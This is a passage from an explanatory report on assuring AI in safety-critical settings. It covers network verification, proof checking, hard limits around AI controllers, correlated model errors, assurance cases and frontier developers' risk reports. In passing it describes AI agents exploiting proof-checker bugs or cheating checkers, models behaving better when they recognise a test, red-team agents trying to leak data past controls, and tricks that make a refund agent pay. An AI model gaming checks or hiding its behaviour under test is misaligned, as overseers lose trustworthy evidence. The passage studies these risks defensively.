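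Developers have a better chance of assuring a single function. EASA's 2024 guidance lists suggesting radio frequencies to a pilot as one use. A developer could freeze a language model, restrict its output to valid frequencies and test it on recorded flights, much as Collins tested its altitude adviser. The assurance would apply only to that function, and the excluded training methods would need special agreement with the regulator. A conventional program or a smaller network might do the same job and require less proof.

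Language models can enter safety-critical engineering more easily as tools. EASA's September paper suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. For example, a model could draft flight-control code, which developers would then have to trace, review and test to level A. Because the assurance would come from those checks, even frequent mistakes by the model would only delay the work. Ryan reports that one finalist in an EASA competition was an AI system that helps engineers work through certification requirements.

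Checking an AI system's output can replace evidence that the system is reliable only if the checks are independent. If the same model writes the requirements, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding could appear in all three, and every test would pass. The approach also works best where checking takes less effort than doing the work. It does not cover an agent that acts thousands of times an hour without review. The operator of such an agent would have to show that the agent, or something that limits its actions, is reliable enough.

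## Mathematical proof, monitors and redundancy

An operator who cannot run enough tests has other ways to justify trusting an AI system. The most ambitious is to prove that the system meets a requirement on every possible input. The operator can also check each result before using it, limit the system with a simpler device, or compare the outputs of several systems.

### Proving a property of a tiny network

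A neural network that has finished learning is a fixed formula, so a program can reason about it. Suppose a small network reads two sensors, x₁ and x₂, and outputs a steering correction y in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The engineer wants to prove that the correction never exceeds 1.5 degrees. A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, could work as follows.

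1. **Bound the inputs.** Each sensor reads between 0 and 1.
2. **Propagate the bounds.** The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 2.
3. **Compare with the property.** The upper bound of 2 is above 1.5, so nothing is settled yet. The bound is too loose because it lets both neurons reach 1 at once, which cannot happen.
4. **Split into cases.** If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

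If the limit had been 0.8 degrees, the verifier would have refuted the property with a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives y = 1.

The method is valid because the bounds always contain every output the network can produce. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, if the enlarged set of outputs satisfies the property, the real network must satisfy it too. The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons could have about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical verifiers avoid most of the splitting into cases by tracking how neurons vary together, and a neuron that stays on or off over the whole input range needs no split.

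### What verifiers can handle

The classic example in neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the encounter and five possible pieces of advice. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks. Verifying a single property took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

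Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that entrants had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu task. The winning program settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 tasks (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows some of the networks in the competition.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
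| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Predicted remaining life stays in the expected range |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | Settings break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
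| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same if between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

The 94% figure is weak evidence about large networks, because VGGNet-16 accounts for only 18 of the tasks, while a sentence classifier with 4,000 parameters accounts for 1,080. For larger networks, some entrants use conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

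Most proofs about images are also local: each covers one picture and its near-copies. One network in the competition labels 83.5% of small test photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier could prove that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 would not change the correct label. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labels only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove the label safe against those changes for 35.5%. Gaining provable robustness therefore means losing a good deal of accuracy, and the proofs don't cover new photographs, such as one taken in the rain.

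### Why this does not extend to language models

Language models are too large for these methods. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they bounded the behaviour of one layer at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied its method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In the model's second layer, the method certified only 47.9% of the queries about attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other, even with input changes limited to 0.001.

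Faster verifiers may overcome the size problem, but they still need a formula to prove. An engineer can write "y is at most 1.5", but nobody can write a formula that picks out every image of a pedestrian, or every answer that would mislead a patient. The competition uses pixel limits in place of the real requirement because they are easy to write down.

The sentence classifier shows how much such a substitute can leave out. Its designers wanted a network to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, however the person words the question. They generated paraphrases of each sentence and used a language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers. Treating each list as a point, they drew the smallest box around the points and used a verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a paraphrase they did not generate may fall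 outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, could not list harmful answers either, so they used a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator to decide which answers count as harmful. They then searched the tree of possible answers to one prompt and added up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they found. The total is a proven lower limit on the chance of a harmful answer, as judged by the chosen method.

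A lower limit can justify rejecting a model, but it cannot show that a model is safe, because the unexplored answers may also be harmful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers, too many for any search to cover.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general way to use proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model.

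In the world model for an AI controller for an insulin pump, one unit of insulin might lower a patient's blood sugar by between 1 and 3 millimoles per litre. The specification might be that blood sugar must not fall below 4. A verifier could then prove that the controller is safe if it never gives more than (s − 4)/3 units, where s is the current level. At a level of 10, the limit is 2 units.

If exercise makes the patient more sensitive, so that each unit lowers the level by 4, those 2 units bring it down to 2. The proof is still valid for the model, but the model doesn't match this patient. The proposal addresses this by calling for world models that overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. If the model allows for a drop of up to 5 per unit, the dose limit falls to 1.2 units, which is safer but may leave the patient's blood sugar too high.

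This trade-off mainly determines whether the approach can work outside well-understood machinery. Engineers have good models of pumps and power grids, but no existing model of how people will respond to an AI system's advice is both wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to permit any useful advice.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a theoretical objection to the proposal, arguing that no fixed verifier can certify every case of compliant behaviour above some level of complexity, however much computing power is available. This rules out a universal verifier, but a verifier that fails to certify some safe systems is still useful if everything it does certify is safe. Developers could also design systems to be easier to verify.

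The proposal has not had a large practical test. Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally set out to demonstrate economic benefits from advanced AI in safety-critical work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools and decided to extend the tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity as the area where it will apply them. The change removed the planned demonstration, but ARIA attributed it to the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that the approach failed.

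### Checking the answer instead of the author

Proof can also cover an AI system's output, which is often much easier than proving anything about the system itself. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. Because the kernel rejects a proof if any step does not follow, the mistakes Claude made while searching for the proof do not affect whether the final version is valid.

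The remaining risks are that the proof proves the wrong statement or that the kernel has a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both. People had already written the formal statement, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

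*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner therefore built a checker and proved, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

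This kind of trust does not require understanding the proof. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) checked the Lean code within a day of its release. He also posted a 265-page guide for human readers, but its second draft still relied on 13 unproved intermediate claims.

Most checkers are much weaker than Lean. Suppose an AI system is right with probability p, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

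(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p]

If the system is right only 10% of the time and the checker passes one wrong answer in a million, about 9 in a million accepted answers are wrong. If the checker passes one wrong answer in 20, as a mediocre set of software tests might, 31% of accepted answers are wrong. With the same tests and a system that is right 90% of the time, 0.6% of accepted answers are wrong. The system's reliability is irrelevant only when the checker is nearly perfect. An agent that cheats also increases the share of wrong answers that the checker passes.

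Tasks differ in how much of the requirement a program can check.

| Task | What a program can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
| Staff timetable | Every written rule about hours and cover | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| Computer program | Results on the test inputs | Results on all other inputs |
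| Summary of a contract | Whether the quotations are genuine | Whether it omits an important clause |
| Medical diagnosis | Little beyond the format | Whether it is right |

In the verification competition, refutations are easier to check than proofs. When a program claims to have refuted a property, the organisers run the network on its counterexample and see whether the property fails. They have no such check for a claimed proof, and can catch a false one only if a rival finds a valid counterexample. The second-placed program, Vibecheck, was largely written by an AI coding agent over two months. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, one for the winner and 94 for the program in fourth place. In the long term, they want entrants to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

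### A simple monitor around a complex component

Engineers may be able to check whether an AI system's decision is dangerous even when nobody can check whether it is good. They often put a simple conventional device between a complex component and what it could harm. They then base the safety claim on that device, which they can analyse completely.

Suppose an AI controller adjusts the heating of a chemical vessel that can hold 12 bar of pressure. A separate circuit with its own sensor cuts the power at 8 bar. Even at full heat, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per second. The sensor takes a reading every second, and the pressure stops rising within two seconds of the cut. The highest pressure the vessel can reach is

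8 + 0.5 × (1 + 2) = 9.5 bar

Nothing in this calculation depends on the AI controller, which could leave the heat on all day without bursting the vessel.

But the circuit can break. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once in 10 million hours on average, and staff repair it after an accident. Even if the controller constantly pushes the pressure up, the vessel cannot burst more often than the circuit breaks, which is about once every 1,140 years. The owner can claim this limit without any evidence about the AI.

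If the owner can tolerate only one accident in 10,000 years, the controller's behaviour matters too. With a test of the circuit every year, a hidden fault lasts half a year on average, so the chance that the circuit is broken at any given moment is

10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁴

The controller may then let the pressure reach 8 bar about once every 4.4 years. By the rule of three, 13 years of operation without reaching that pressure would support the claim with 95% confidence, and 13 identical vessels could provide this evidence in one year. Without the circuit, the owner would need 30,000 accident-free years.

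The argument holds only if 0.5 bar per second really is the maximum, the circuit's design is correct, and the controller cannot alter the circuit or its sensor. The danger must show up in something simple to measure, early enough to act on. There must also be a safe state to switch to. Shutting down works for a vessel, which can then cool, but not for an aircraft in flight. Finally, the owner must tolerate a shutdown each time the controller reaches the limit, even if that happens every week.

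Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an AI agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted computer account. The restrictions should be permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. For example, a payment system could refuse any refund above $100 and stop all refunds once they total $2,000 in a day. This would cap the loss at $2,000 a day however badly the agent behaved, but it would not limit the number of mistakes, because the payment system cannot check whether a particular $80 refund was deserved.

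An operator might use a second language model to check whether the refund was deserved. That model's design would not be simple or fully analysed, so the safety claim would depend on how often both models make the same mistake.

### Why failure probabilities do not simply multiply

Multiplying two systems' failure probabilities gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two failure probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

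P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and, for two equally reliable systems, 1 if they always coincide. The table shows the effect of a fairly modest correlation of 0.3.

| Each system fails | Both fail if independent | Both fail if ρ = 0.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 times |
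| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 31 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 301 times |

The same correlation does far more damage when failures are rare, which is where engineers most want redundancy to work.

Independence is often a reasonable assumption for parts that wear out, since wear in one bearing has little to do with wear in another. It is a less safe assumption for design faults in software, because different programmers may make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

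Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two of those cases.

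Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. For example, several programmers tested whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one point was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain them.

Redundancy still helped. One can calculate how a majority vote among three versions picked at random from the 27 would perform, using the published counts.

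| Arrangement | Failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 702 |
| At least two of three fail, as observed | 37 |
| At least two of three fail, if independent | 1.1 |

The vote makes failure about 19 times rarer, but it would make failure more than 600 times rarer if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one problem, using short programs written mostly by inexperienced programmers. They concluded only that redundancy may be less effective than the theory predicts.

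Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that versions fail independently at the lowest target failure rates either. To confirm that two versions almost never fail together, testers would have to run the pair for as long as they would run a single program with the same target.

### Correlated failure among language models

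Writing multiple versions of a program used to be expensive because each one took another team of programmers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have started experimenting with them again. Asking several models the same question costs even less than producing several versions of a program.

Measurements so far suggest that different AI models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that their wrong answers often matched. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

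A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when forecasting real events, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. The human figures come from other research, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

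Choosing models from different developers is the obvious remedy. Gorbett and colleagues tested it with 15 open-weight models from five families, measuring how often two models accepted the same false claim. With classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. These models made so many errors that many would have coincided by chance. For rare failures, the same fall in correlation would remove about 28% of joint failures, but the rest would still be hundreds of times more common than they would be if the models failed independently.

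They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives a minimum rate of shared errors, but it misses every case where both models consistently believe the wrong claim.

Comparing outputs works better when disagreement leads to a safe stop instead of a vote. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much, because the crew could land without it. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. An operator could similarly have two language models decide on each refund and send disagreements to a person. If each model is wrong on 1%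 of the yes-or-no decisions and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they disagree on 1.4% of decisions and make the same undetected mistake on 0.31%. That is about a third of one model's error rate, but 31 times the 0.01% the operator would expect if the errors were independent.

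## Assurance cases

Tests, hard limits and monitoring each give an operator a partial reason to trust an AI agent. An assurance case sets out how they together support one claim, and what must be true for them to do so. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

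An assurance case leaves developers free to choose their methods but requires them to show that the methods worked. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended this approach for critical software in the US because testing alone is usually not enough and even an organisation with an excellent process can produce a seriously flawed program. Its rule of thumb was that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as writing it.

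### A case for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that runs on a rented language model and can issue refunds. The shop claims that fewer than 1 request in 10,000 leads to a wrongful refund of more than $100. A refund is wrongful if the shop's written policy does not allow it, given the order record and any evidence the customer supplied. The claim covers English chat requests handled by one version of the model with fixed instructions and tools.

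By the rule of three, tests alone would support this claim with 95% confidence after 30,000 runs without a failure. A hard limit in ordinary payment software reduces that number. The software lets the agent refund only the logged-in customer's own orders, never for more than the customer paid and never twice. The shop's records show that only 5% of requests come from customers with a refundable order above $100. The other 95% cannot lead to a refund of that size, whatever the agent does. The claim therefore holds if the agent's failure rate on the remaining requests is below

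10⁻⁴ / 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻³

or 1 in 500, which takes only 1,500 clean runs to show. The software also refuses any refund above $300. If the agent handles 100,000 requests a month and fails at the claimed limit, it makes ten of these wrongful refunds a month, which cost at most $3,000.

After launch, the shop monitors whether the argument still holds. About 5,000 requests a month fall in the risky 5%, and staff audit a random 500 of them. If they find no wrongful refunds in three months, the shop has another 1,500 clean cases, this time from real customers. It also tracks whether the share of risky requests stays at 5%.

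The table sets out the case. The first confidence figure comes from the tests, and the others are the kind of judgement the shop's engineers would have to make.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fails on fewer than 1 in 500 risky requests | 1,500 clean test runs | The result may be luck | 95% |
| The test requests resemble real ones | Testers drew them from recent logs | Customers may invent new tricks | 95% |
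| Markers recognise wrongful refunds | They caught errors planted in sample cases | The samples followed last year's policy | 98% |
| Customers get the version that the shop tested | The provider's version number | The provider may change the model silently | 98% |
| The payment limits work | Code review and tests | Staff may be able to override them | 99% |
| At most 5% of requests are risky | A year of order records | Christmas shoppers spend more | 98% |
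| The agent has no other way to cause such a loss | A review of its tools | It may be able to issue store credit | 95% |

### Finding the doubts

A doubt that could break the argument is called a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method that makes the search for defeaters part of writing the case. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not justify the claim. The markers' outdated samples are an example, because they provide no evidence about the rules that have changed since. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, as it would be if auditors found five wrongful refunds among 500 risky requests.

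The shop can answer a defeater by showing that it is harmless, or by changing the system or the case. Suppose a reviewer points out that the agent could grant three wrongful refunds of $60 in one conversation. No single refund exceeds $100, but the shop loses $180. The shop could rewrite the claim to cover the total refunded per request, apply the payment limits to that total, and recalculate the 5% share. Some doubts will remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby require the people responsible to examine each one and consciously decide whether to accept it.

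They also want each step to be deductive, meaning that if all the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. In many existing cases, the sub-claims only make the claim likely. A deductive step usually needs an extra sub-claim that the list of sub-claims is complete, such as the last row of the table. If nobody can support that sub-claim yet, it stays in the case as a visible gap.

Evidence also has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. "The agent passed 1,500 tests" could describe an agent that failed 200 others, so the evidence has to be 1,500 successive passes with no failures left out. One measure of the weight of evidence e for a claim c is

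[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose a good agent fails on 1 risky request in 5,000 and a bad one on 1 in 250. The good agent passes 100 tests in a row with probability 98% and the bad one with probability 67%, so the weight is 0.19. Over 1,500 tests, the probabilities fall to 74% and 0.2%, and the weight rises to 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby think a rough judgement of low, medium or high is enough in most cases.

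Another tool is the countercase, in which a second team argues that the claim is false. The team needs only one strong defeater, meaning a reason to reject the claim. For the refund agent, it might look for a message that always gets the agent to pay. If one risky customer in 500 learned that message, that alone would make the claim false.

### What makes the case expire

Pan and colleagues want every reliability case to contain a list of changes. The tree of sub-claims helps the shop write this list because it shows which evidence each change affects. A new model version requires another 1,500 test runs but doesn't affect the evidence on the payment limits. A new refund policy requires the shop to check the markers again, and a new tool that issues store credit requires it to reassess the last row of the table.

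A case can also become invalid even if the shop changes nothing. If the share of risky requests doubles to 10% before Christmas, a failure rate of 1 in 500 on those requests means 1 in 5,000 overall, twice the claimed limit. The shop would then need 3,000 clean runs instead of 1,500 to support its claim. It could arrange in advance for the payment software to send all refunds above $100 to staff until the evidence is up to date.

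The National Research Council gives the reuse of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software in Ariane 5 as an example of such a change. The software was dependable on Ariane 4, but its assumptions about its surroundings no longer held on Ariane 5, and it failed catastrophically.

### The AMLAS method for machine-learning components

The refund agent might rely on an image classifier to decide whether a customer's photograph shows a damaged item. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that covers such a component. Each of its six stages produces evidence and a piece of the argument.

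1. **Scoping.** The shop works out how the classifier could contribute to a wrongful refund, which is by reporting damage that is not there.
2. **Requirements.** It turns this into measurable limits, such as accepting at most 1 undamaged item in 500, including in dim or blurred photographs.
3. **Data.** It shows that the photographs are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keeps separate sets for training, internal testing and verification.
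4. **Learning.** It records why it chose the type of model and how it trained and tested it.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on photographs the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** It checks the classifier inside the whole system, including what happens when a photograph is unreadable or the classifier is wrong.

A failure at any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. For example, if verification shows poor results on glass, the shop may have to collect more photographs of broken glasses.

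York designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, and it fits the classifier much better than the language model. The shop did not train the language model or choose its training data, so it has little evidence for the data and learning stages. It has to rely on verification and on the limits around the model, which is why the refund case depends so heavily on the payment software.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

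In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues proposed that developers justify deploying frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, with one or more of four arguments. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that AI advisers with a proven record judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues described how companies and governments could use safety cases, but wrote that it was still largely unclear what these would look like.

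UK AISI made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has since published templates. One is for arguing that a model cannot add much to the danger of cyberattacks because it fails at tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack. Another covers an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak data. Testers build versions of the agent that try to leak data and measure how often the company's controls stop them. The case must also show that the testers' versions were at least as capable of leaking data as the real agent, and that the controls work as well in daily use as in the tests.

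*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyber misuse. One sub-claim is that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, but a defeater casts doubt on the speed. Assurance 2.0 allows the writers to record this as a residual doubt and weigh only the remaining evidence, which concerns whether monitoring detects the attacks at all. That evidence does not support the one-day limit, so a weaker claim would be safer.

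Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier cases share the name of the engineering practice but lack most of its content. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, with tests as a final check. In frontier cases, the argument is mostly that a finished model is safe because testing revealed no problems. One AISI template cites evidence directly for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The criticism about design is fair, but developers cannot easily address it. They can record their choices of data and training method, but nobody can yet derive a large network's behaviour from those choices.

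### Developers' risk reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed documents of this kind. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, one such report was 186 pages long.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour in a model, on eight claims. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that Anthropic has not noticed. Its four sub-claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process, and tests of the models. Each sub-claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they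 can justify a stronger conclusion if they do not share a weakness. However, if models behave better when they recognise a test, both the latest tests and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Claim 7, that Anthropic's analysis of threats is sufficient, has the same role as the last row of the refund table.

The August report also revealed a defeater that Anthropic had missed when it published its February report. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic downgraded the February report's verdict. The shop would be in the same position if it found that its payment limits had never applied to customers who used the mobile app.

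Outside reviewers have found other weaknesses. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The main evidence was a survey in which 16 employees judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the result would have been compatible with a 49% chance. METR found the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on its own tests and the model's months in public use.

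In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public and private versions of the August report differed in emphasis. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate of the speedup just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

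### What a nuclear or aviation regulator would require

A British nuclear operator writes its own safety case, but the regulator's specialists assess it before the plant may run, and they can demand more evidence or refuse permission. For protection software, they expect two separate arguments, one based on the developers' use of excellent practice and the other on an independent examination of the finished product, which may include statistical testing. Aviation regulators rely less on free-form arguments. They agree with the developer at the start on how it will meet each DO-178C objective, then inspect the records at several stages.

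Anthropic's reports would not satisfy nuclear or aviation standards. They use words such as "very low" where a nuclear or aviation case would have a target failure rate or a list of objectives that the regulator had accepted in advance. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody knows how to measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. The timing of reviews is easier to change. METR's verdict on the July models appeared on 5 November, whereas a reactor cannot start up until its review is complete.

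The reviewers also have far less power than a regulator. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not change or remove anything. METR's access had improved by November, and it could state where redactions affected its findings. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for its evaluations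 but accepts model access and usage credits from the companies.

Regulators also keep evidence confidential, including much of a reactor's safety case. But a nuclear inspector who finds that evidence inadequate can stop the reactor, while METR can only publish its disagreement.

### Cases written to persuade

On 2 September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) called the case a lamentable piece of work that had missed the best chance to prevent the accident. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was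 safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

A company faces the same pressure whenever it writes a case for a product it wants to release. METR saw a mild form of this in Anthropic's survey of its employees, which included a table of questions about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think this had put strong pressure on those employees, but thought such follow-ups could bias the results.

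Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the practice but make the documents shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that writers would look for danger instead of defending a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers assess a risk case, similar to Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, alongside the developer's safety case. Either approach helps only if the opposing team has enough access and time to find real faults.

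### Confidence that nobody can calculate

An assurance case can be much weaker than any of its parts. If the sub-claims in the refund table are independent, confidence in the whole case is the product of their confidences, or about 80%. If they are not independent, it could be as low as 78%, because the doubts could add up to 22%.

But most of the figures in the table are judgements. Nobody can measure, for example, a 95% chance that the agent has no other way to cause a loss. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in a case and showed that all of them can give implausible results when their inventors' examples are changed slightly. Another approach counts resolved defeaters, or doubts about the case, so a case with seven of nine doubts resolved scores 7|9. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method does not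 define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. An author could also improve the score by listing trivial doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the numbers are most useful for exploring which sub-claim matters most. In the refund case, raising the confidence in the payment limits from 99% to 100% would add less than one percentage point to the total. Settling the doubt about other routes would add about four, so the shop should examine the agent's tools first. This ranking does not depend on the numbers' exact values, unlike a claim that the case gives "80% confidence".

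### Hazards that nobody listed

An assurance case can address only the doubts that somebody has raised, and a long list of resolved defeaters can make an incomplete case look thorough. The refund agent's hard limit gives some protection against unforeseen tricks because it blocks any refund above $300, whatever the reason the payment is wrong. A model that advises people or writes software has no single point where ordinary code can limit the damage in this way, so an incomplete list of hazards is more dangerous.

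Monitoring can reveal hazards missing from an assurance case, but only after they have caused an incident or a near miss. The case then needs an owner who will reopen it. Safety engineers complain of "shelf-ware", cases that companies file away after approval and never update.

### Whether cases prevent accidents

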